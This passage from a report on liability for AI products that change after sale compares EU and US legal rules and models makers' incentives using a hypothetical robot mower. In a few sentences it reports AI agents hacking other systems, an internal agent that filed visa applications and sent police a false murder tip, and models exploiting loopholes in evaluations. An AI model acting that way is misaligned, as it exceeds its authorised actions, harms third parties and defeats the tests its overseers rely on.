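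Negligence law may still cover careless testing. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Congress reacted within days. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. Senator Josh Hawley later called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" in a letter quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Several of the laws inspired by the attack would also apply to AI that companies sell, though the attack itself is little guide to how a court would treat a bad update.

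### Strict liability without a defect

Porcaro would treat advanced AI as American law treats blasting with dynamite. A company that blasts rock pays for the damage from flying debris even if it took every precaution, because precautions cannot remove all the danger. Porcaro argues that AI companies describe their own models similarly, as increasingly good at hacking and impossible to safeguard completely. The company that hosts a model and the person who uses it could then be jointly and severally liable for harm from using or testing it. Judges and juries would not have to master the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done.

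Weil has argued since 2024 for a similar rule covering the training and deployment of advanced AI, and for compulsory insurance. He would also allow punitive damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) again argues for changing the law so that AI companies are liable for what their systems do.

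Under such a rule, it would hardly matter when a model changed. If a supplier replaced a model and the new version broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to prove that the new version caused the harm, but not that either version was defective.

The rule would probably not help the child injured by the mower. Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and only if it is not in common use. Robot mowers are common, and a €6 lock on the stopping threshold would remove much of the danger. Even if the mower relied on a very advanced model, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that made the model abnormally dangerous, such as harm from hacking, and not an injury caused by the mower's failure to notice a child.

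The reference to physical harm is also the main legal obstacle for victims of hacking, who usually lose data or money. Porcaro admits that a court might refuse to extend the rule that far, but replies that some cyberattacks cause physical harm and that state legislatures could change the rule. Defendants will also argue that using AI is now an everyday activity. That argument is much weaker for a company that runs hundreds of hacking-capable agents with few safeguards.

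### Liability of the operator, with compulsory insurance

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law that focused on the operator of an AI system instead of its maker. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They could escape liability only for events beyond anyone's control, and could not argue that the AI had acted autonomously. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault.

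Parliament recognized two kinds of operator. A *frontend* operator controls how the system is used and benefits from it, like the mower's owner or the garden-service company. A *backend* operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, as a maker does when it keeps updating a mower. The plan was one of the first to base liability on continuing control, but product liability law still applied to backend operators it already covered.

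It also dealt with updates. The operator of an ordinary system could show care by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and regularly installing all available updates. Oddly, if the mower in Case A counted as an ordinary system, the owner's prompt installation of the dangerous update would be evidence of care, and the family would have to pursue the maker. If the mower counted as high-risk, the owner would be liable despite taking care, and the insurer would pay.

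Parliament would have capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million for each accident. The child's €300,000 is well below that, but if a faulty system injured ten people in one accident, each with losses of €300,000, they would receive €2 million in total, or €200,000 each.

Critics of compulsory insurance for owners object that an owner can't inspect the software and shouldn't pay for behavior the maker chose. Supporters reply that car owners already insure against brake failures they could not have prevented, and their insurers can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Compulsory insurance works well if it is cheap and widely available. But insurers might refuse to cover a new type of AI system with no accident record, and requiring insurance would then effectively ban the system.

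### Treating an AI's acts like an employee's

An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some scholars would apply this rule to AI agents, so that a company could not reduce its liability by replacing workers with software. The rule would suit products that change after sale, because a court would consider what the agent did at the time of the accident, not its condition when it was sold.

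In Case D, the court would ask whether a human gardener who drove a mower into the child would have been careless. If so, the garden-service company would pay, whether the mower had changed through an update, retraining or its own learning.

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was a tort, a wrong for which the law awards damages, and that an AI system has no legal duties to breach. Courts could judge an AI agent's acts as if a human had done them, but LawAI warns that this could obscure important differences between people and machines. It would rather give AI agents legal duties of their own.

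An AI system's breach of duty could make its "employer" pay without the system becoming a legal person with its own money and rights. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, whose paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), reject legal personality for AI and insist that liability must ultimately fall on people or companies.

Identifying the employer is harder. The garden-service company is a plausible candidate because it sends its mowers out to work. In Case B, the owner decides when the mower runs, but the maker decides how it recognizes obstacles and what it learns. Courts have long struggled with similar disputes about workers whom one business lends to another. The comparison is therefore much better suited to businesses that use AI agents for work people used to do than to a household machine.

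### No-fault compensation funds

A compensation fund would pay injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1986, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. New Zealand has compensated nearly all accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in return largely bars lawsuits over them. The European Parliament suggested a fund for harm caused by robots in 2017, but in 2020 it opposed using public money to fill gaps in insurance.

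With 100,000 mowers on the market, a levy of €9 each would pay three injured children in full. Their families would not have to find out which software version was running. They would only have to prove that the mower caused the injury, which is easy after an accident with a blade. Proving causation would be much harder for someone who blames a chatbot for a mental illness, and the fund would need its own procedure for deciding such claims.

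The usual objection to a fund is that a careful maker pays the same levy as a careless one. The fund could charge companies with more accidents a higher levy, or sue a maker that released an untested update. But suing would require investigating the update, which would bring back some of the cost the fund was meant to avoid. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for research into combining several approaches to liability for AI agents. A fund seems most useful as part of such a combination. It could, for example, compensate the child in Case C, who was injured before anyone could have discovered the flaw.

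### The withdrawn EU directive and the attempt to revive it

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of adopting Parliament's operator plan. The directive would have kept national fault rules and made claims easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced the AI's behavior, though the company could have rebutted this. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

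The proposal had no separate rule for updates or learning. For high-risk systems, however, a provider's failure to correct a dangerous system immediately was among the breaches that could have supported a claim. The proposal would have mattered most for losses that the revised Directive does not cover, such as a job applicant's loss from discrimination by a recruitment program or a company's loss from a cyberattack.

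The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over the issue in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and called for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

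*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission also considers the AI Act sufficient for autonomous agents. The interview lists Axel Voss among the members of Parliament who see gaps. Voss belongs to the center-right and led Parliament's work on the 2020 plan, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

Kokalari's point about timing is reasonable, since parts of the AI Act and the whole of the revised Directive had yet to take effect. But the AI Act does not replace a liability law, because the fines the Commission can impose on companies under it do not compensate victims. Reviving the 2022 text would only partly solve this, as a claimant would still have to prove that somebody breached a duty. As of early December, the Commission had made no new proposal.

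### The bills in the US Congress

American legislators are considering several bills and drafts, but by early December Congress had passed none of the four below.

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Defenses and limits | Updates or learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for careless design or warnings, broken promises and defective products; deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse AI | No strict liability for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification | No specific rule |
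| CLAIM Act draft | Developers, for harm caused by their AI agents | Reasonable care is no defense | None reported |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking by AI agents | Developers that took reasonable precautions would not be liable | None reported |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models, which would have to design against catastrophic risks | Developers could challenge a blocked release in court | No text published by mid-September |

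The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by his office, Hawley says it would let parents and consumers sue "when AI products harm them or their children". Unlike the revised Directive, the bill covers financial and reputational harm, and it would apply to new lawsuits over past injuries. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

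For products that change, the bill mostly repeats the uncertainty in current law:

- **Case A.** A court would judge the design "at the time of sale or distribution". The family could argue that sending the update was a distribution, but the bill does not define the word.
- **Case B.** The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in a product. That helps the family, but it may cover only behavior that results from how the maker produced the mower, not from how it learned in the garden.
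- **Case C.** For a claim about warnings, the maker must have been able to foresee the danger when the mower "left the developer's control". A court could decide that a mower its maker can still update has not left that control, which would come close to the EU rule.
- **Case D.** The garden-service company would be liable as a developer if its retraining was a substantial modification. If the original software also contributed, each company would apparently owe only the portion of the harm it caused.

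Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. A developer would be liable even if it had tested an update carefully, so the family in Case A could benefit more from this draft than from the AI LEAD Act, provided a mower counts as an AI agent.

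Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act concerns only hacking. It would amend the federal hacking statute and add both civil and criminal liability, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly reckless use. Neither test depends on a sale, so the bill could cover a company that tests its own agents, as well as one whose update gives an agent new hacking skills. Hawley announced the bill on 29 September, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported two days later that the senators had introduced it.

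Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, wrote the duty-of-care draft. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The reported terms do not specify whether a victim could sue for breach of the duty. An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026).

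Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new lead sponsor, because Durbin is retiring. States may act sooner. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would treat AI as a product, while some other states would protect companies that follow recognized risk-management practices.

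### Open-source developers and the case for existing law

According to Stanciuc's account of the European debate, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Restricting the framework to such models would exclude mower makers and most small software firms. It would still cover OpenAI, so Altman's support is not simply an attempt to burden competitors. But it could also cover developers that publish powerful models for anyone to download, and they would find liability harder to manage than OpenAI would.

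Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that gives a model away earns no money from each copy to pay for insurance. It can't see who is using the model, withdraw a copy or install a safety fix, and users can remove its safeguards. Kahn also suggests that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses, presumably because companies that have to pay for harm would want more control over how their models are used.

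Supporters of strict liability can answer that a developer knows before publishing a model that it will lose control of it, and that strangers should not bear the risk of the decision to publish. The argument is convincing for a model that can hack on its own, but much less so for a volunteer's program that identifies birds. A law could exempt noncommercial projects, as the revised Directive does, or place liability on whoever runs the model. Porcaro's version mostly places it on whoever runs the model, since it applies to hosts and users.

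The White House doubts that new legislation is needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want AI companies to be liable for what they build, but argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough, and that few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer had to be.

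Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, speaking at a Senate hearing on 30 September, praised judge-made law as flexible enough for new situations but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The two positions are compatible. Judges can apply negligence law to a careless mower update without new legislation, but they can rule only on the disputes that reach them, and settlements can end a case before any appeals court rules. In an earlier statement to the Senate, LawAI similarly expected existing law to work well in some cases, but warned that courts could be slow to respond and that some victims would go uncompensated.

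## Comparing what each rule gives makers reason to do

Companies adjust to liability rules long before anyone sues them. A rule that fully compensates the injured child can still give the maker a reason to ignore a flaw, hide a fix or sell mowers it can't repair. A version of Case C with simple figures shows how the rules differ.

### A flaw that comes to light after a year

Suppose the company sells 100,000 mowers with a flaw that nobody could have discovered at the time but that comes to light a year later. Over the following year, the flaw would cause ten injuries of €300,000 each, or €3 million. A software fix costs €1 million and prevents nine of the ten. With the fix, the flaw costs society €1.3 million (€1 million for the fix and €300,000 for the remaining injury), so the maker ought to send it.

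If liability depends only on what anyone could have known at the time of sale, the development-risk defense protects the maker from liability for all ten injuries. The maker pays nothing if it ignores the flaw and €1 million if it sends the fix, so it has no reason to send the fix unless it worries about its reputation or a regulator.

On the better reading of the revised Directive's control rule, the maker loses that defense once the flaw is discoverable. Ignoring the flaw then costs the maker €3 million, compared with €1.3 million for fixing it.

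A negligence duty to repair products after sale leads to the same decision. A maker that ignores the flaw pays €3 million for all ten injuries. The fix would have prevented only nine, but each family can show a 90% chance that it would have prevented theirs. A maker that sends the fix has taken reasonable care, so it pays only the €1 million for the fix, and the one family still injured gets no compensation.

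Many American states require at most a warning. Suppose a warning costs €50,000 and prevents three injuries. A maker in Iowa that sends the warning has probably met its duty, so it saves €950,000 by not sending the fix. Under the control rule, a maker that sent only the warning would pay €2.15 million for the warning and the seven remaining injuries, so the fix would still be cheaper.

These figures are for a case in which every injured family sues and wins. If fewer than about 37% of them do, ignoring the flaw costs the maker less than fixing it under the control rule. The EU's presumptions for claims that are excessively hard to prove therefore affect both whether victims get paid and whether makers repair their products.

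### Removing the update channel

Now suppose the maker can spend €500,000 before the sale to build a mower that can't receive updates. That mower leaves the maker's control on the day of sale, so only the knowledge available on that day counts. If the flaw later comes to light, the maker owes nothing for the ten injuries. It has spent €500,000 to remove the update channel instead of the €1.3 million that keeping the channel would have cost.

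| Rule | Maker ignores the flaw | Maker sends the fix | Maker removed the update channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability settled at sale, with the development-risk defense | €0 | €1 million | €0.5 million |
| Control rule | €3 million | €1.3 million | €0.5 million |
| Negligence duty to fix after sale | €3 million | €1 million | €0.5 million |
| Strict liability without the development-risk defense | €3 million | €1.3 million | €3.5 million |
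| Total cost to society | €3 million | €1.3 million | €3.5 million |

The maker has to decide whether to keep the channel before it knows whether the flaw exists. If the chance of a flaw is 30%, keeping the channel costs the maker €390,000 on average under the control rule, so it keeps the channel. Removing the channel becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds about 38%. Under a negligence duty, the maker also has reason to remove the channel if the chance exceeds 50%, because it isn't careless for failing to send a fix it can't send.

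Strict liability without the development-risk defense does not create this temptation, because the maker bears the same costs as society in every column. This is a good argument for rejecting the defense, as countries such as Finland have done, but rejecting it does not make undiscoverable dangers easier to insure.

Few companies are likely to remove the update channel before sale. Many buyers want updates, and without the channel companies could not remotely fix dangers that were discoverable at the time of sale, for which they remain liable. The family could also argue that a mower nobody can repair remotely was defective from the start. The Cyber Resilience Act's coming duty to supply security updates will make removal harder too.

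The temptation to give up control is greater later in a product's life. By 2033 the company may earn nothing from its 2027 mowers, and shutting down their update server would save money as well as end its control. If the control rule does have this side effect, makers will probably shorten support periods rather than sell mowers without an update channel.

### The same repairs, but different prices

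Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why strict liability and negligence can lead a company to take the same care. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as it spends more, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes the total cost *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the company pays *h* after every accident, so it bears this total cost and chooses *x\**. Under negligence it avoids liability by spending *x\**, so it has no reason to spend more, and if it spends less it must pay *h* after every accident.

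The rules differ in how much of the harm the price includes. With the fix, the flaw costs society €13 per mower. The maker pays all of that under strict liability but only €10 under negligence, because it doesn't pay for the tenth injury. Under negligence, it can therefore sell mowers €3 too cheaply, and people buy too many of them. The gap is small here but would be large for a product that remains dangerous even when its maker takes every reasonable precaution.

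Negligence also requires the court to judge the company's precautions, and some of them leave no evidence. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI company, it might be how seriously its engineers take an odd test result. A company gains little under negligence from care that a court can't see, but under strict liability it saves money whenever that care prevents an accident. Much of the care behind an AI product takes place inside the company, so this point favors strict liability more for AI than for most other goods.

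If victims always receive full compensation under strict liability, they have less financial reason to be careful themselves. Reducing an award for the victim's own fault, as the revised Directive allows, mostly solves this problem. The problem matters more for an owner who ignores a safety update than for a neighbor's child.

### Whether it pays to look for dangers

So far, the flaw has come to light by itself. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance the flaw exists, and that only a study of the mowers' usage data would reveal it.

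| Rule | The most the maker would spend on the study |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | €510,000 |
| Negligence, if the maker must fix only flaws it knows about | Nothing |
| Negligence, if the maker must also fix flaws it should have known about | €600,000 |
| Best for society | €510,000 |

Under strict liability, finding the flaw saves the maker €1.7 million, the same amount it saves society, so a 30% chance of finding it is worth €510,000 to each. If a negligence rule covers only known flaws, the maker is better off not looking, because it would have a duty to spend €1 million if it knew of the flaw. If the rule also covers flaws the maker should have known about, finding one saves it €2 million, so it may spend slightly too much on research.

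These results match the economic literature. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to do the right amount of research, while the effect of negligence depends on how the rule is framed. In other work, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can encourage too much research, because a company that meets the standard of care avoids all liability.

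American law mostly avoids rewarding makers for staying ignorant, since section 10 of the Restatement covers risks the seller should have known about. The EU's development-risk defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a maker can't protect itself simply by ignoring published research. But if the evidence exists only in the mowers' usage data, a maker that collects none might argue that nobody could have found the flaw. Courts could reject that argument by counting data as accessible knowledge if the mower could easily have sent it.

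Collecting data helps only if someone reads it. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently discovered this months later while searching old logs. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any *known* incidents immediately. That order has the same weakness as a negligence rule for known flaws, because a company can avoid having to disclose incidents by not searching its logs.

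Liability based on hindsight raises a different problem, because a company can't design around a danger that nobody can see. The added liability raises the company's costs without helping it decide what to change. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) studies the practice of judging a design with hindsight, as some American courts did in the asbestos cases. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) lists that paper among the works showing that liability for products that seemed safe at launch can keep safer products off the market.

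That criticism mostly does not apply to the control rule if courts consider only knowledge available by the date of injury. The maker of the flawed mower is then liable for failing to discover and fix the flaw in 2028, when it could have, rather than for failing to foresee it in 2027.

### Fixing a flaw without telling anyone

A recall can look like an admission of fault. In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer privately learns that its product may be dangerous and has to decide whether to withdraw it. Withdrawal prevents future injuries, but it also prompts lawsuits from earlier victims who might never have sued, including some whose injuries had another cause. Manufacturers therefore recall products too late and do too little research into their risks. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it, but close to 15,000 people had done so within a year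 of the withdrawal.

Suppose the mower's flaw had been discoverable all along, and six people have already suffered injuries of €300,000 each that they blame on careless owners. If the maker announces the fix, all six will claim, and it will pay €3.1 million in total, more than the €3 million it would pay for ignoring the flaw. But a software company, unlike Bayer, can send the fix under the heading "general improvements" and pay €1.3 million.

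The silent fix prevents nine injuries and leaves six people uncompensated. For products that receive updates, the effect Ben-Shahar describes therefore probably leads to more secrecy rather than fewer repairs. Secrecy also reduces safety, because owners who don't know why an update matters are more likely to postpone it, and other makers whose products have the same flaw don't learn about it.

Rule 407 and the revised Directive's preamble make it less risky for makers to disclose a fix, because they limit what claimants can use it to prove about the earlier version. But announcing a fix can still alert people the earlier version harmed, so regulators have to address unannounced fixes directly.

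In October 2021, the US road safety agency asked Tesla to explain why it hadn't filed a recall for an update that helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. Tesla had sent the update to its cars while the agency was investigating crashes into such vehicles. The agency wrote that a manufacturer must file a recall for any over-the-air update that corrects a safety defect.

### Releasing early and patching later

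Cheap updates also reduce what a maker loses by missing a flaw before the sale, so it has less reason to test. Suppose there is again a 30% chance that the mowers have the flaw, and a new test would reveal it before the sale, when removing it costs nothing. If nobody could repair the mowers later, a maker that had to pay for the injuries would spend up to €900,000 on the test. If the maker can send the fix later, it would spend at most €390,000 under the control rule and €300,000 under a negligence duty.

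Some of this reduction is sensible, because a flaw that is easy to repair does less harm to society. But the calculation depends on the maker finding the flaw before it hurts anyone. An early release can injure people before the flaw is repaired, and the development-risk defense may leave them without compensation.

Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, finds a similar effect in a model of a manufacturer that learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it. The manufacturer puts the most effort into safe design when it has no liability, less under strict liability and the least under a duty to warn after sale. But overall, no liability works worst and the duty to warn works best, because the duty gets people to stop using a product at the right time.

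The surprising result for no liability depends on buyers being able to see how safe a design is, an assumption that fits AI badly. Spier's buyers pay more for a safe design because they know that nobody will warn them later, but few people can judge the safety of a mower's obstacle detection in a shop. The buyers in Spier's model are also the victims, so it leaves out bystanders such as the neighbor's child. Spier admits that a duty to warn works this well only if courts know the risk, the cost of reaching owners and how much people value the product, and calls these "heroic assumptions."

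Spier's model also shows why strict liability leads to too few recalls of physical products. A manufacturer that buys back a dangerous product counts its own savings but not the benefit to owners, so it offers too little, too rarely. Even a generous offer can fail to bring products back. BernzOmatic sold about 40,000 gas heaters for $35 each. After carbon monoxide from the heaters had killed almost 40 people, it offered $250 for each one returned, but more than 7,000 apparently remained in use. A software fix avoids this problem because the owner keeps the product and may not have to do anything.

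Spier cites an older estimate that one third of recalled vehicles are never fixed. If the mower's fix required a visit to a workshop and a third of owners never went, it would prevent six injuries rather than nine, and the total cost would rise from €1.3 million to €2.2 million. Over-the-air recalls can reach far more cars. Tesla recalled 362,758 cars this way in February 2023 because of its "Full Self-Driving" software, and the two million in the Autopilot recall that December.

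An update can reach every car without fixing the problem. In April 2024 the road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the December update was adequate, after reports of 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Recall statistics that count installed updates therefore overstate how much safer the cars became.

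Liability can also delay a release. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, model a company that invests in the safety of self-driving cars and chooses when to launch them. They vary the share of accident losses that the company pays and take most of their other figures from the US car market, including 7.4 accident claims a year per 100 ordinary cars.

| Share of accident losses the company pays | What happens in the model |
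|---|---|
| 0% | The earliest launch, with about 12 accidents a year per 100 cars at first |
| Between 0% and 29% | A later launch with safer first models, and safer cars in the long run |
| More than 29% | The company never develops the car |

A higher share of liability slows early investment, because the company expects to sell fewer cars and sell them later. For the first eight years, the company with no liability knows the most about making its cars safe. The company that pays 29% takes 20 years to overtake the other two companies in the comparison. Overall welfare falls as the share rises.

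A negligence standard does better in this model because a company that escapes liability once its cars reach a set level of safety hurries to reach that level. The researchers' formula puts the best standard at about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars. This is stricter than the roughly 9.6 that immediate costs and benefits alone would justify, because a stricter standard makes the company invest more in safety early on. Both rates are higher than for ordinary cars, because some buyers in the model value a self-driving car enough to outweigh the extra accidents. Accepting those accidents may be reasonable for society as a whole, but it's hard to justify to the people hurt in the first few years.

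The 29% figure depends on development costs that Dawid and Muehlheusser chose so that the model would have such a threshold, so it is not a measurement. They also assume that each car's safety stays the same after it is sold. If updates could improve cars already on the road, every investment in safety would reduce the company's liability for the whole fleet. Strict liability would then encourage more early investment than the model predicts, and the delay would probably be shorter.

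Testing before release is also becoming less informative for the most capable AI models. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. If so, more flaws will be discovered only after sale, and the incentive to monitor and repair will matter more than the incentive to test.

### Switching off learning

A company that is liable for what its products learn can avoid the risk by selling products that don't learn. Suppose owners would pay €4 more each for a mower that learns, or €400,000 in total. A maker that has to pay €300,000 per injury will keep the feature if learning causes one additional injury and drop it if learning causes two. Both decisions are right if the €400,000 reflects the feature's full benefit.

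Under the 1985 Directive, by contrast, a maker that can rely on the later-defect defense may keep the feature even if it causes ten injuries. The new rule could make makers too cautious if courts blamed learning for accidents that had other causes, since makers would then pay for harm they didn't cause. Makers can reduce that risk by recording what each mower has learned, so the rule also gives them a reason to keep such records.

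### Companies that cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying. Suppose a startup with €800,000 in assets makes the flawed mower. It can't afford the €1 million fix, and if it ignores the flaw it loses at most €800,000, however many people get hurt.

Under the control rule, a company with €1.2 million loses everything whether or not it sends the fix, because the fix and the remaining injury together cost €1.3 million. Under a negligence duty, it keeps €200,000 if it sends the fix, so it has a reason to act. Strict liability therefore works best on companies that have money or insurance, which is one reason many proposals for strict liability include compulsory insurance.

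Several young AI companies sell products to millions of people but may have few assets compared with the harm they could do. Kahn's October 2026 newsletter lists a bankruptcy filing by Character.ai, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued after her son's death. In a bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually compete with other creditors. Joint liability helps them if a richer company, such as a model supplier, is also liable.

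### What happened to medical implants and small aircraft

No study has measured how liability changes the behavior of companies that update AI products. The closest evidence comes from older industries where liability rose or fell sharply.

After Vitek, whose jaw implants had failed, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants. Several suppliers then placed restrictions on selling to companies that made permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compare how innovation changed in implants and in technologies that this surge in liability did not affect. They find that implant innovation fell sharply, but patenting of the plastics themselves did not change significantly.

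Suppliers of general-purpose AI models are in a similar position. If a supplier charges the mower company €1 per mower, it earns €100,000 from the whole fleet, but a single injury could cost it €300,000, so it might refuse to serve companies that make machines with blades. Unlike DuPont, which couldn't change its plastic once a surgeon had implanted it, a model supplier can often correct its model, so making it liable could improve safety as well as reduce supply. The study measures innovation, not injuries, so it doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

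*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by Galasso and Luo, examines lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. Both the companies sued and others selling the same kind of device became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less. AI companies might react to lawsuits over chatbots in the same way, by continuing to research risky features without releasing them.

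Owners of small planes apparently took more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. A 1994 US statute ended most claims against manufacturers once a small plane was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) estimated how owners and pilots changed their behavior when planes reached that age. The end of manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

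That result applies only partly to AI products. The manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so ending their liability removed little incentive to make those planes safer. A mower maker that can send updates has much more influence over its mowers' safety. Even if mower owners reacted as strongly as pilots, a 13.6% reduction would prevent between one and two of the ten injuries, while the fix prevents nine. Pilots also risk their own lives, whereas a careless mower owner mostly endangers other people. The study is more relevant to businesses that retrain or closely supervise an AI product, since they control much of the risk.

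Liability can also make products so expensive that people keep old ones. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that small-aircraft makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase, and estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Fuel prices and a large supply of used planes could also have contributed to the fall in sales.

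This effect should be weaker for AI products as long as updates keep old machines safe, because a mower sold in 2027 can run software from 2032. But it could be just as strong if makers respond to liability by ending support early and owners keep using the old machines.

### How insurers price or exclude AI risks

Insurance changes these incentives because the insurer pays for the injuries. With a 30% chance that the flaw exists, the expected loss is €9 per mower if the maker would ignore the flaw and €0.90 if it would send the fix. An insurer that can check how makers handle flaws can charge much less to those that fix them, but if it charges every maker the same, a maker gains little from fixing flaws.

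Insurance can discourage companies from researching their products' dangers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may prefer to buy cover before it learns how dangerous its product is, because insurers could then put it in a more expensive category. They add that insurers usually renew policies every year and can raise the price after a loss, which limits the effect.

Several insurers have tried to exclude AI risks instead of pricing them. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI.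 AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

Verisk's exclusion may apply to the mower if its obstacle detection relies on a general-purpose model that generates text or images. It probably would not apply if the mower uses a simple program that only classifies what the camera sees. A maker should check which kind the mower uses before the sale, and again if its supplier replaces the model.

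Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. Tran notes that major insurers are piloting policies for chatbot errors, and explains that private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and the harm is easy to measure. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that can pay when a system performs worse than it did at first, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. To sell such cover, the insurer has to test the system at the start, which creates a record that could later help an injured person too.

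Insurers worry most about one mistake that causes thousands of losses at once. Worn blades cause accidents at different times, and premiums from the other owners pay for them, but a bad update reaches all 100,000 mowers on the same night. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that produced 10,000 losses at once. The newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims.

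Few insurers publish what they charge for AI cover, so it is hard to tell whether they reward companies that monitor their products and repair them quickly.

### The rules compared

Nobody has yet compared these rules for AI products in practice, so the ratings below are based on the mower figures and the research on older products.

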